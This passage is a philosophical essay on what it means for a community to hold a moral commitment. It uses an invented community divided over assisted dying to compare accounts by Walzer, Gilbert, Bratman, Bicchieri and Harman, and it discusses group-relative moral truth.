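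If all 99 members are committed to living as the founder did, even the summative account implies that the community has that commitment. But the commitment has no definite implications for assisted dying until someone decides which of the founder's qualities mattered most.

### Walzer's critic and Dworkin's objection

Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that justice requires a society to distribute each social good according to what that good means to its members. If Americans understand medical care as something for people who need it, they should not distribute it according to wealth. In his view, people who share these meanings can still disagree about how to interpret them and where one good's sphere ends and another's begins.

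Ronald Dworkin reviewed Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He pointed out that the United States paid for medical research and for some care for the old and the poor, while richer people bought better care for themselves. Dworkin concluded that because Americans disagreed about how much care the state should provide, they had no shared understanding to appeal to and could not use Walzer's theory to decide what to do. Walzer had written that a society whose members disagree should be "faithful to the disagreements", partly by providing "alternative distributions". Dworkin asked whether this meant medical care for the poor in some cities but not in others.

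Walzer replied in The New York Review of Books that July. People from radically different cultures may need a political compromise, he wrote, but people within one culture often interpret the same meanings differently. Such a dispute "displays rather than denies the existence of shared meanings". Both sides in the usual American arguments about affirmative action, for instance, accepted that jobs should have something to do with talent. A social critic can therefore argue from values her community shares. When she complains that rich people are buying public offices, her listeners already believe that offices should not be for sale.

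Walzer borrowed an idea from Dworkin to show how one interpretation could be better than another. Dworkin had imagined a judge called Hercules, who decides hard cases by finding the principles that underlie existing law. Walzer wanted critics to do the same for a society's morals. Dworkin answered that when several readings fit the record fairly well, Hercules chooses the one closest to what abstract justice requires. Walzer can't take that step, because he thinks justice depends on a society's own understandings. American medical care fits at least three readings: that it belongs to the market, with some mistaken exceptions; that it should go to those who need it, with some backsliding; and that justice requires exactly the existing mixture.

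Dworkin seems to win this argument. Walzer says that deep and inclusive interpretations are better than shallow and partisan ones. That standard may rule out some interpretations but would probably leave more than one. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly complained that Walzer offered no clear method for resolving conflict. But Dworkin's objection doesn't show that people who disagree share nothing. Dworkin himself says in his rejoinder that people can belong to a common tradition at one level of abstraction and disagree at a more concrete one.

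A member might tell the elders that the community has always allowed dying people to refuse treatment, and that helping someone to die is no different. This is the kind of internal criticism Walzer describes, and it might persuade more of her neighbours than a lecture on autonomy would. The elders could reply that the community has always distinguished between refusing treatment and seeking death. Both readings fit the community's history. A member who entirely rejects the principle about innocent life would need to start from something else that the others accept, such as the value of mercy.

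Walzer's best-known example is the Indian caste system, which he suggested might be just by its own standards because social meanings there were "integrated and hierarchical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few readers found this inspiring, and that many contemporary Indian thinkers regard caste as an unfortunate legacy. It is also hard to tell whether a whole society shares such beliefs. People at the top of a hierarchy usually control its texts and ceremonies, so anyone who asks what the society believes is likely to hear their version. If people at the bottom obey because they have no alternative, their obedience doesn't show that they share the belief. Similarly, a visitor who read the 99 members' official teaching and watched everyone attend services could easily conclude that they all agreed with it.

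Walzer's example supposed that the villagers really did accept the doctrines behind caste. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he added that rulers have to justify their power by appealing to ideals that other people can accept, so critics can hold them to those ideals. Morrice (2000), in *The liberal-communitarian debate in contemporary political philosophy*, doubts that such a critic can ever distance herself enough from her community to judge it. Critics have often used their rulers' own ideals against them, but this works only where the rulers profess ideals that support the criticism.

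### Agreeing for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each citizen accepts the principles for reasons from her own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless it is voluntary, while an atheist might support it because he doesn't want anyone to impose a religion on him. Because these citizens think the principles are morally right, Rawls distinguished their agreement from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win.

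Rawls did not think this made citizens a community. He used that word for a society united in one comprehensive religious or moral doctrine, and, as Morrice notes, he believed a state could maintain such unity only by oppression.

Taylor has proposed a similar consensus for human rights, in which people from different civilisations would agree on norms but disagree about what justifies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they would probably agree only on very abstract norms. For example, a committed Muslim who accepts amputation for theft and a Western liberal who is horrified by it can both oppose cruel and unusual punishment. This objection is a good reason to doubt that such a consensus will settle contested rights, but the agreement could still protect people from punishments that both sides consider cruel.

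All 99 members of the invented community might agree that nobody should pressure a dying person to end her life. Ruth would agree because she thinks any such death is wrong, and many of the dissenters because they think the choice belongs to the patient. The hospital could put this norm into its policy without offending any of them, whereas the official teaching has only 33 supporters. But their different reasons would lead them to disagree if a patient asked for help to die without being pressured. The hospital's staff probably accept the norm too, so agreeing on it doesn't make people members of the same community.

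### When there are two communities

Taylor thought that people without common terms of reference would not be one society "but several". He described how this can happen gradually, as common meanings wither and groups begin to describe social life differently. MacIntyre's account suggests that a tradition has divided when people no longer recognise the same texts and voices, and Gallie's suggests that it has divided when they no longer claim the same exemplar. On all three accounts, indifference is better evidence of a split than bitterness, because people who call each other heretics still think there is one faith to get right.

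The Reformation is an awkward case, however, because Catholics and Protestants understood each other very well and both claimed to be the heirs of Jesus, yet they ended up with separate churches and clergy. It seems best to say that they shared a tradition but not a community, since many communities can share one tradition.

Moral traditions are hard to count. Evnine, borrowing an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, says that the Christian right and the Christian left could belong to two traditions that overlap in their early history, as two roads can share a stretch. Dworkin argued against Walzer that moral traditions "are not clubs" in which each person holds one membership card. American liberals and the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian movement, agreed that the state should act justly towards everyone but disagreed sharply about how far it should involve itself in its citizens'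 moral lives. Whether they shared a tradition depends on how specifically we define it.

The size of the moral disagreement is a poor guide to whether the 99 members still share a community with the elders. Those who think it is sometimes right to end an innocent life disagree more with the elders in principle than those who compare assisted dying to stopping a treatment. But as long as they keep taking their objections to the elders, and the elders keep answering, they are dissenters within one community. If they instead appointed their own council, held their own services and lost interest in what the old council teaches, there would be two communities, even if nobody had changed their mind about assisted dying.

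## What it takes for a group to hold a moral commitment

The elders and the dissenters in the 99-member community still belong to one community, but the newspaper may have been wrong to report that the community condemns assisted dying. Whether the report was wrong depends on what it takes for a group to condemn something. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several conditions, but most of them were writing about group beliefs, shared intentions or social norms, so the conditions need some adapting to fit moral commitments.

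### Counting the members

The simplest answer, known as the simple summative account, is that a group holds a moral commitment if and only if all or most of its members hold it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view of group attitudes in 1975. He thought that when people say the working class is determined to resist a law, they mean only that all or most workers are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, accounts of this kind treat a statement about a group's attitude as shorthand for a statement about most of its members.

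A more complex version also requires the members to have *common knowledge* of their agreement. Each knows that most of them hold the commitment, each knows that the others know this, and so on. Suppose most people in a village are secretly ashamed of eating meat, and each thinks she is the only one. The added condition explains why it would be odd to say that the village disapproves of eating meat, since the villagers don't know that they agree.

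*Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) argues that summative accounts don't capture what people ordinarily mean when they say that a group believes something. For example, a poetry discussion group can settle on a reading of a poem and hold it as a group even if most members privately prefer another reading and went along with the group's choice to keep the discussion moving. *On Social Facts* (Gilbert, 1989) adds a case in which the members agree but the group has no view. A college's food committee and library committee have the same members, who all think that students eat too much starch and know that they agree. The food committee may have reached a view about starch while the library committee has none. But an account that only counts members' opinions has to give both committees the same view, because they have the same members.

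A defender can answer that these people hold the opinion as members of the food committee and not as members of the library committee. This is probably true, but it returns us to our original question of what it is to hold an opinion as a member of a group.

### Joint commitment

Gilbert's own answer starts from personal decisions. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, describes a woman called Sophia who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way and is annoyed with herself. Sophia's decision committed her even if she made it on a whim, and she could have cancelled it by changing her mind. A joint commitment is similar, except that two or more people impose it on themselves together. In the basic case, they do so by meeting two conditions:

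1. Each of them openly expresses a readiness to join the others in committing them all.
2. It is common knowledge among them that everyone has done so.

If Bob asks Lily whether they should dance and she says yes, they have met both conditions. People can also commit themselves jointly to believing or valuing something. They must then act together, as far as they can, like one person who believes or values it. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty doesn't have to believe this herself, but she must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem. *Shared intention and personal intentions* extends the account to intentions, which Gilbert thinks a group can have even if no member personally has them.

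Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, unless the parties have some special understanding that allows it. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) applies the same idea to leaving a joint activity early, which requires the others' agreement. The parties also gain the standing to demand that each of them conform, and to rebuke anyone who doesn't. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait for Roberta and Marco starts to walk off, Anna has a standing to call him back that a passer-by lacks. She may still be wrong to use it, for instance if he has just had a call from a hospital.

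As Andersen (2017) explains, someone who has joined in a group belief owes it to the others not to express a contrary one, and they may rebuke or even ostracise her if she does. Gilbert thinks this pressure can slow scientific change, and it could presumably slow moral change too. But she allows dissenters to say that they *personally* disagree, which makes it clear that they aren't speaking for the group.

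Gilbert's main argument is that joint commitment best explains these rights. She claims that people who have an agreement, a convention or a collective belief always have the standing to make demands of one another. Joint commitments give people that standing, so she concludes that joint commitments probably underlie all three. The argument is persuasive about agreements but less so about collective beliefs, since people who don't already accept her account may doubt that collective beliefs always involve these rights.

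### Interlocking intentions

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, tries to explain shared action using little more than the plans that individuals make for themselves. He describes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston together, and gives five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. (This excludes someone who plans to bring a friend along in the boot of the car.)
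3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is more or less out in the open between them.

Bratman claims these conditions are enough for a shared intention, but not that every shared intention has to meet them. The travellers can have different reasons for going. This makes the account attractive for groups whose members disagree, because they could share a policy of treating assisted dying as wrong without sharing a reason for it. Each member would have to intend that they keep the policy together, partly because the others intend it too.

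On this account, the travellers have no general obligation to each other. Someone who shares the intention but knowingly fails to board the plane is irrational, because he has not done what his own intention requires. Whether he has also wronged his companion depends on further facts, such as whether he promised to go. Bratman asks what obligation people could have to each other if they are committing torture together, or if one has coerced the other. He also imagines readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated self-interest, playing beautifully in a string quartet while insisting that they owe each other nothing.

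The torture case is not much of a problem for Gilbert, since she doesn't think the obligations of joint commitment are moral ones. People who agree to do something terrible gain standing to make demands of each other, although none of them ought to do what they agreed. The quartet is more difficult, because its members have explicitly disowned the obligations and play just as well. Gilbert could say that they are mistaken, but her argument relies on how people ordinarily understand acting together. *Intuitions about joint commitment* tested that understanding on a large sample of people. It found no evidence that commitment is essential to joint action from the participants' own point of view, and concluded that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action. That weakens her argument but doesn't show that Bratman is right, since his examples also appeal to intuition.

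### Norms as expectations or attitudes

People can also uphold a rule without sharing an intention. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by its effect on what people prefer to do. A norm exists in a population if enough of its members know that the rule applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to conform to it on two conditions:

- *Empirical expectations.* They believe that enough other people conform.
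- *Normative expectations.* They believe that enough other people expect them to conform, and may punish them if they don't.

A social norm can exist even if not everyone who prefers to conform on these conditions is conforming. For example, a norm of returning favours can exist in a town where everyone has recently come to believe that nobody returns them. But the preference to conform must be conditional. Someone who would refuse to help with an assisted death whatever her neighbours did or thought is following a personal moral rule, and Bicchieri would not count her refusal as obedience to a social norm.

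In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms in terms of normative attitudes instead. These include judging that people ought to do something, expecting it of them, and being disposed to blame those who fail to do it. On their account, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have such attitudes towards it, and a significant proportion know that this is so.

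Their account also distinguishes moral norms from social ones by why people hold the attitudes involved. A norm against torture is moral if people think torture is wrong whatever anyone's customs are, while a norm that guests take off their shoes is social if people accept it because that is what people do here. So a group's norm about a moral subject can be a social norm, if its members accept it because it is the local custom.

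### Four test cases

The accounts are easier to compare if we set the elders aside for the moment and suppose that the 99-member community has no official teaching. Consider four versions of it:

1. *Hidden agreement.* All 99 firmly believe that assisted dying is wrong. Nobody has ever mentioned it, and each assumes that the others have no opinion.
2. *An empty rule.* Nobody privately thinks assisted dying is wrong, but everyone openly treats the rule against it as binding. They teach it to their children, rebuke anyone who breaks it and accept rebukes themselves.
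3. *Open dissent.* Sixty-six members condemn assisted dying and expect everyone else in the community to oppose it. The other 33 say publicly that they reject this view.
4. *Turnover.* All 99 condemn assisted dying and hold one another to that view. Then 50 of them move away, and 50 newcomers arrive who have not thought about the subject.

The table shows whether each account implies that the community as a whole condemns assisted dying, or has a norm against it.

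| Account | Hidden agreement | An empty rule | Open dissent | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | Yes | No | Yes, if "most" is enough | No, until a newcomer agrees |
| Summative with common knowledge | No | No | Yes, if "most" is enough | No, until most agree and all know it |
| Joint commitment | No | Yes | Only if the 33 had once joined in | Not for all 99, until the newcomers join in |
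| Interlocking intentions | No | Yes, if all intend to keep the rule together | No, only the 66 can share the intention | No, until the newcomers form matching intentions |
| Conditional preferences | No | Yes, if each conforms because of the others | Yes, if 66 is enough and their preferences are conditional | Yes, if 49 is enough and their preferences are conditional |
| Normative attitudes | No | A social norm, but not a moral one | Yes, if 66 is a significant proportion | Yes, if 49 is a significant proportion |

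Only the simple summative account implies that the community has a commitment when agreement is hidden. This counts against the account, because none of the 99 could hold another to a view she didn't know he had. On Bicchieri's account, hidden agreement fails to produce a norm for a different reason, which is that these people would oppose assisted dying whatever they expected of one another.

The empty rule divides the accounts more deeply. Experiments have shown that people enforce norms they privately reject, so the case isn't purely hypothetical. The accounts that imply the rule has some force differ over what would happen if the members discovered one another's real opinions. On Bicchieri's account, the norm would probably weaken, since each member would stop believing that the others expected her to conform. If the members had made a joint commitment, it would stand until they cancelled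 it together, and they would still be entitled to rebuke a member who helped with an assisted death before then. The attitudes that Brennan and his colleagues describe could also survive the discovery, if each member thought that people should keep the rule for as long as it was the community's rule. Members of a university can feel that way about a form of address they all find silly.

An empty rule, though, is probably not a *moral* commitment. The members can hold one another to account, which is part of having such a commitment, but none of them accepts that assisted dying is wrong. The distinction in *Explaining Norms* seems right here. If every member would gladly see the rule abolished, the community forbids assisted dying without morally condemning it.

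When the 33 dissent openly, much depends on whether they ever joined in a joint commitment. If they did and later changed their minds, they remain bound by it, and the others may rebuke them. If they never joined, the 66 may have a joint commitment among themselves, but the community as a whole does not. On the summative and norm accounts, this history is irrelevant, and all that matters is whether 66 of the 99 are enough. None of these accounts specifies how many are enough. Bicchieri has a reason not to, since one person may need to see nearly everyone conform before she does, and another only half.

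Moral disagreement affects a group's obligations differently from its commitments. Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, holds that people have a collective moral obligation only if careful thought leads enough of them to see the same joint action as morally best. She adapts a case from Bernard Williams, in which a captain will have twenty villagers shot unless Jim and Jane together kill one of them. On her theory, if Jim and Jane reasonably disagree about what to do, they have no collective obligation either way. A joint commitment, however, can outlast this kind of disagreement. If both views are right, a divided community could be committed to opposing assisted dying without having a collective moral obligation to oppose it.

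The turnover case poses the greatest problem for the simple summative account. After the 50 members leave, 49 of the 99 condemn assisted dying, just short of a majority. On this account, the community stops condemning it on the day the newcomers arrive, and starts again as soon as one of them is persuaded. People don't normally think that a church's morals change every time a group of converts joins. Bratman's conditions have a similar problem, because each person's intention includes an idea of who "we" are, and half of those people have gone.

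Bratman tries to solve this problem in a later book, *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). According to Brown's *Bratman on institutional agency* (2025), Bratman recognises that an institution's intentions can survive changes of personnel, and that some members may not share those intentions or even know about them. He therefore bases his account of institutions on *social procedural rules*. Such a rule exists when people regularly use a certain procedure to settle questions and endorse it as a standard. The institution then counts as intending or accepting whatever the procedure favours.

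If the members regularly let the elders settle such questions, and endorse this way of settling them, then on Bratman's later account the elders' teaching is the institution's position, even though most members reject it. Gilbert can reach the same result. In her example, a wife tells her husband that he can decide where they go, and he says "Okay". Their joint commitment to let him decide then allows him to create new joint commitments for both of them. Sixty-six dissenters could be bound by the elders' teaching in the same way, if they had joined in giving the elders that authority.

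### Members who never expressed readiness

Two dancers can clearly become jointly committed, and 99 people who worship together plausibly could too. A church with a hundred million members could not satisfy Gilbert's conditions in the same way. Most of its members will never meet one another, many became members as babies, and nobody has asked the rest whether they are ready to condemn anything.

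Gilbert replies that readiness can be tacit and can spread gradually. People in a large population can express it by going along with a practice, and they can know that others have done the same without knowing who they are. If most people in a country sing its anthem and scold those who talk through it, they may become jointly committed without anyone proposing it.

This reply makes the account more realistic but its conditions harder to verify. Going along with a practice can express readiness, but it can also result from fear, habit or lack of interest. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. A man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he would have to jump into the sea to leave. The dissenters in the 99-member community might be in a similar position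 if leaving meant losing their families.

The political philosopher Laura Valentini raises a further doubt. She says that if she jumped a queue and somebody accused her of violating their joint commitment, she would not know what commitment they meant. She thinks people can be obliged to respect a norm without having jointly committed to it, for example when they visit a foreign country. On her account, a norm consists of beliefs and intentions that many individuals hold publicly, and we should respect it because we should respect those individuals.

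A defender of joint commitment could drop the idea that people first express readiness and then become committed. Perhaps it is enough that they have grown up accepting criticism from one another as fellow members. This would explain why a stranger who scolded Ruth for missing a service would seem impertinent, while another member would not, even if both felt equally strongly about attendance. The change is probably worth making for large communities, although it brings the account much closer to the norm accounts, since it describes a pattern of attitudes instead of something that people did together.

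### Belief, acceptance and motive

Another objection to Gilbert, made by philosophers such as K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers, is that the groups she describes only *accept* propositions and don't believe them. Belief responds to evidence, and people can't believe something just because it would be useful. Acceptance is a policy of treating something as true, which people can adopt for practical reasons. A lawyer can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. The poetry group adopted its reading because the members wanted to move on, which looks more like acceptance than belief.

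Gilbert replies that philosophers worked out these features of belief by studying individuals, and that group beliefs may not need to have them. People say that groups believe things, and a theory of group belief should start from what they mean by this.

The objection matters less for moral commitments than for beliefs about the weather, because a moral commitment is itself a kind of acceptance. But motive still poses a difficulty. Suppose the elders condemned assisted dying only because a rich donor asked them to. Even if members obeyed the teaching and scolded those who didn't, many people would deny that the community had a moral commitment.

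Brown makes a similar objection to Bratman. She imagines two companies that adopt the same environmental policy, one out of concern for the environment and the other to attract green customers. Only the first deserves praise, so an account of institutions needs to cover their reasons for acting. Bratman allows that an institution may have none. In his example, a company decides to send medical supplies abroad because some of its members want to relieve suffering and others want to keep promises to donors, and the company takes no position on which reason is its own. He also suggests that the company's procedure can result in a decision that includes an aim, such as sending the supplies *in order to* relieve suffering. Brown answers that a company can write a noble aim into its policy to make a profit. It might even make sure that the policy helps wildlife, because green investors are checking.

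Adding up what members know or think doesn't supply the missing reasons. In Brown's example, a man in a university department has sexually harassed a colleague. Both of them know about it, but neither has told anyone. If the department had all its members' evidence, it would have evidence of the harassment and might be to blame for ignoring it. That seems unfair if the department has excellent complaint procedures that nobody has used.

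Brown concludes that we need a more robust realism about institutions than Bratman offers. Her examples show that an official statement isn't enough to establish a motive. But she tells the two companies apart by their records. One has repeatedly put profit first, while the other has accepted lower returns for environmental goals. We could judge the elders the same way, by asking whether they kept to the teaching when it cost them donations. Their record consists of what individuals did, so the need for a motive does not by itself refute individualism.

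### What individual facts fix and what they explain

Two individualist claims are easy to confuse. The first, supervenience, is that facts about individuals fix the facts about groups. The second is that we can describe and explain a group's commitments in terms of individuals. Guala says that if the philosophy of social science has a received view, it is that the first claim can be true while the second is false.

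Every account in the table is compatible with the first claim. Gilbert says she does not mean that a new centre of consciousness comes into being when people become jointly committed. Two groups whose members had expressed exactly the same things in identical circumstances would have the same joint commitments. But she rejects the second claim if "individual terms" cover only personal beliefs, intentions and so on, because she thinks social theory also needs the concept of a joint commitment.

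In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) give a more general reason why one of the two claims can be true without the other. They accept that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, but argue that many different arrangements of individuals can produce the same social fact, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. If each of the 99 members either accepts or rejects a commitment, there are 2^99 possible patterns, and a majority accepts it in exactly half of them. So even on the simple summative account, about 3 × 10^29 patterns would give the community the same commitment.

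Variety matters to explanation when a social regularity is *robust*, which means that it would hold even if the individual pattern behind it were different. Imagine a doctor in the community who refuses to help a patient die because the community condemns it and would shun her. Call the exact pattern of the members' attitudes on that day P. An account of causation that List developed with the philosopher Peter Menzies says that a cause has to make a difference to its effect, which requires two things:

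- If the cause is present, the effect occurs.
- If the cause had been absent, the effect would not have occurred.

The community's commitment passes both tests, because the doctor would have helped if the community had not condemned assisted dying. P passes only the first. If one member had changed his mind, P would not have existed, but the community would still have condemned assisted dying and the doctor would still have refused. So the commitment, not the exact pattern of attitudes, explains her refusal.

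The same test sometimes supports the individualist. If the doctor refused because her mother, who is one of the 99, would have been heartbroken, the mother made the difference and the rest of the community is irrelevant. List and Spiekermann think political science contains explanations of both kinds, and they take examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

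Some philosophers object that if P was enough to make the doctor refuse, the commitment played no part in the refusal. The reply is that something can be enough to produce an effect without being what made the difference to it. For example, a current of exactly 40 amps is enough to blow a 13-amp fuse, but the fuse blows because the current is too high, and 39 amps would blow it too.

A better individualist objection is that "most members accept it" is a statement about individuals, and it covers all 3 × 10^29 patterns at once. Bicchieri's conditions also cover countless patterns without mentioning any particular person. So multiple realisability doesn't defeat the second individualist claim if all the patterns share a feature that we can state in individual terms.

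If communities can hold a moral commitment in different ways, the facts about their members that underlie it may have nothing in common. Suppose the 99-member community has condemned assisted dying for a hundred years. At first nearly everyone believed it was wrong. Later the members deferred to a council that most of them disagreed with, and later still they kept the rule only because each expected the others to enforce it. An individualist could define the commitment by joining these three descriptions with "or", but would have to add to the list whenever a community found another way to hold it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about money in 1974. Coins, shells and cheques can all be money, but no physical description captures what they have in common.

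The second claim is therefore more plausible for some commitments than for others. Bicchieri's conditions may fully describe a village's norm against jumping the queue. They are much less likely to describe what a church has condemned for centuries, while its members, its procedures and their reasons for obeying have all changed. In the 99-member community, doctors refused to help patients die in every decade of that century. A historian could accurately describe the members' attitudes in each decade, but none of these descriptions would explain why the doctors kept refusing after the attitudes had changed.

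## If moral truth depends on the group, which group?

A newspaper can report that the 99-member community condemns assisted dying without taking a position on whether the community is right. But some philosophers think that what a community accepts helps determine what is right for its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines this view as the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Assisted dying is wrong" could then be true for one group and false for another, just as "January is a winter month" is true in Norway and false in Australia. Relativism goes further than observing that societies disagree about morality, and it doesn't imply that they should tolerate one another.

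Disagreement within groups is a more urgent problem for relativists than for anyone else. If nobody can tell whether the community condemns assisted dying, the newspaper can reword its report, and Ruth can still ask whether assisted dying is wrong. A relativist can't separate the two questions so easily, because if moral truth depends on a group's code, and it is unclear which group's code applies or what it requires, it is also unclear whether it would be wrong for Ruth to help a friend arrange an assisted death.

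### Whose code, and what it requires

Ruth belongs to a religious community, a country and a family, and perhaps to a profession. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there seems to be no objective way to divide humanity into the groups whose codes matter. Choosing a division would itself be a moral decision. Someone who says that the law and customs of Ruth's country, rather than her religion, settle what she may do for her friend has already made such a decision.

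A relativist can reply that no single group has to set the standard. A man can be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, and neither description is more correct than the other. In the same way, an act can be wrong by the standards of Ruth's religion and permissible by the standards of her country.

This works well enough for describing people, but Ruth also has to act. A pregnant woman might belong to a church that teaches that abortion is always wrong and a nation that regards it as a woman's right. She can't both have an abortion and not have one. Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, accepts that a person may hold two moralities that make conflicting demands. His example is Sophocles's Antigone, who has a religious duty to bury her brother, though the king forbids it. If she accepts both moralities, it can be true relative to one that she ought to bury him and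 true relative to the other that she ought not to.

Harman's answer avoids contradiction, and some people who reject relativism also believe in moral dilemmas. But they can at least look for a consideration that outweighs the others. A relativist has to explain which group's standards the woman should use to weigh them.

Relativism also seems to make dissenters wrong by definition. If a society's moral code is whatever most of its members believe, then the first person in a slave-owning society to say that slavery was wrong said something false. Her claim became true once most people agreed with her, and on this view the society's morals changed but did not improve.

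The best reply is that people can be mistaken about what the basic standards of their own code imply, so a dissenter can be right when nearly everyone else is wrong. Before the American Civil War, for example, opponents of slavery could appeal to values that other Americans already held, much as Walzer's social critic does. In the invented community, the members who compare assisted dying to stopping a treatment accept the principle about innocent life but think the elders have misapplied it. If they are correct, the official teaching is false by the community's own standards, even if no council ever withdraws it.

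But the relativist now has to say which standards are basic, and members can disagree about that too. The 33 who think it is sometimes right to end an innocent life reject a principle that the other 66 accept. If they are mistaken because they are outnumbered, the majority is again right by definition, this time about basic standards. A relativist could say instead that the basic standards are those that reasonable and well-informed members would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we should then consult only members rather than reasonable and well-informed people everywhere. A relativist who consulted all of them would come close to giving up relativism.

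### Harman's implicit agreements

Harman had already proposed a source for a group's moral authority. In a 1975 essay, published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), he argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement. They can do this without a ceremony or contract, as long as each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same. They may not be able to state what they have agreed, just as the members of an orchestra can recognise a breach of their understanding without being able to say what that understanding is.

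The theory covers only what Harman calls *inner judgments*, such as the judgment that someone ought to do something or that it was wrong of them to do it. He writes these as Ought(A, D, C, M), where A is a person, D is a type of action, C is the considerations that bear on it and M is the motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given C and that A has the attitudes M, D is the action that the best reasons support. Normally, M consists of intentions that the speaker, the listeners and A all share.

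Suppose a contented hit man, raised to respect his criminal "family" and despise everyone else, is about to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say this is wrong of the hit man, because our moral considerations give him no reason not to do it. We can still call him a criminal, send the police after him and say that such murders are terrible.

Harman's main evidence is that most people consider the duty not to harm others stronger than the duty to help them. They think, for example, that a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others who need organs, even though doctors also have a duty to help as many patients as they can. Harman explains this difference as the result of bargaining. Everyone gains from an agreement not to harm one another, but under a demanding agreement about aid, the rich and strong would give most of the help and get little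 back. So the parties settle on a strong rule against harm and a weaker one about helping.

On this explanation, the rich and strong got a weaker duty to help because of their bargaining power, but it is hard to see why the poor should respect that arrangement. They may have been prudent to accept the terms, but we don't usually think people are morally bound by terms they accepted because they had no choice.

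Harman replies that the rule against forced agreements is part of our agreement. If our agreement also includes terms that some people accepted only because they were weak, it is incoherent, and we can criticise it by its own standards. He imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts slavery because of a myth that slaves are less than human. If the society's other principles imply that nobody should own a human being, its slave owners ought to free their slaves, whatever they believe.

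The reply works only if the agreement contains the right principles. Harman imagines a slave society whose agreement includes nothing that counts against slavery. He would call that society unjust and its slavery bad, but would not say that it was wrong of the owners to own slaves. He thinks such a society is unlikely, since its members would have to see nothing arbitrary in treating people differently according to whether they were born slaves. Even so, the slaves' complaint that their masters are wronging them shouldn't depend on what the masters accept.

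Gilbert's joint commitments bind a member who changes her mind, but people can leave Harman's agreements simply by no longer intending to keep them. If a well-informed member of the 99 has thought carefully and rejects the principle about innocent life, Ruth can't truthfully say that it would be wrong of that member, by that principle, to help someone die. The dissenter is no longer wrong by definition, but the community can't hold her to its principle either. It may still have a claim on her if she also intends to abide by the elders' decisions, as many people who stay in a community do.

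### From the group to the individual

In Harman's 1978 essay, a person's group has very little bearing on which moral demands apply to her. A demand applies only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance of non-moral facts, poor reasoning or some non-moral mental defect. Harman thinks the rule against killing does not apply to some professional criminals in the United States because they meet none of these conditions, although they live among people who do. If each person's acceptance decides which demands apply to her, the relativist might as well say that moral truth is relative to individuals.

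The problem of multiple membership leads to the same place:

1. People belong to several groups, and the groups' codes can conflict.
2. No group's code automatically has authority over the others.
3. So a person's own standards must decide which code applies to her.
4. So moral truth is relative to each person's standards.

The view in the last step is usually called *subjectivism*. It makes clear which standards apply, but it gives up much of what attracted people to relativism about groups. They wanted to say that morality is more than personal opinion without defending a single morality for everyone. A subjectivist also has trouble explaining how people can be mistaken about their own values. One way to allow for mistakes, which Harman credits to the philosopher Richard Brandt, is to treat "abortion is wrong" as the speaker's claim that she would feel bound not to have an abortion if she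 had a normal mind, no bias and all the facts.

Brandt's suggestion doesn't solve the problem of disagreement. Tersman (2021) illustrates the problem in *Moral Disagreement* with a simple form of subjectivism. On this view, when Jane says that eating meat is wrong, she is reporting that she disapproves of it, and when Eric replies that it is permissible, he is reporting that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, so Jane and Eric aren't contradicting each other, although they certainly seem to be.

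Subjectivists can say that Jane and Eric disagree in their attitudes rather than their beliefs, as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. Another reply is that they are disputing a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it, so from anyone's point of view at most one of them is right. Both replies preserve a kind of disagreement, but neither provides a shared standard by which Jane or Eric could be mistaken.

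Group relativists can explain disagreement better when the disputants share standards. Tersman notes that the disputants' beliefs are then incompatible, because they make opposite claims about what the same standards permit. Group relativism should therefore have its greatest advantage over subjectivism in explaining disagreement within a community. But that advantage is limited to disputes among members who accept the principle about innocent life and disagree about how it applies, and doesn't extend to disputes with members who reject the principle.

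The third step of the argument is also weaker than it looks. The pregnant woman may accept both her church's standards and her nation's, so the two can still conflict when moral truth is relative to her own standards. She can weigh them against each other, but if her standards don't settle how, subjectivism gives up a shared moral truth and still doesn't determine what she should do.

### Velleman's local moralities

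J. David Velleman (2015) tries to give the group a more important role. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he compares moral guidance to directions. A pedestrian in New York who asks the way to Washington Square wants to hear "straight ahead". Telling her that the square is straight ahead for someone walking south on Fifth Avenue would help only if she knew that was the way she was walking. He thinks "wrong" works similarly, as short for "wrong for us". An anthropologist who reports that a practice is wrong for the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, is stating a fact about them, whereas a Mbuti speaker who says that it is wrong is telling other Mbuti how to act.

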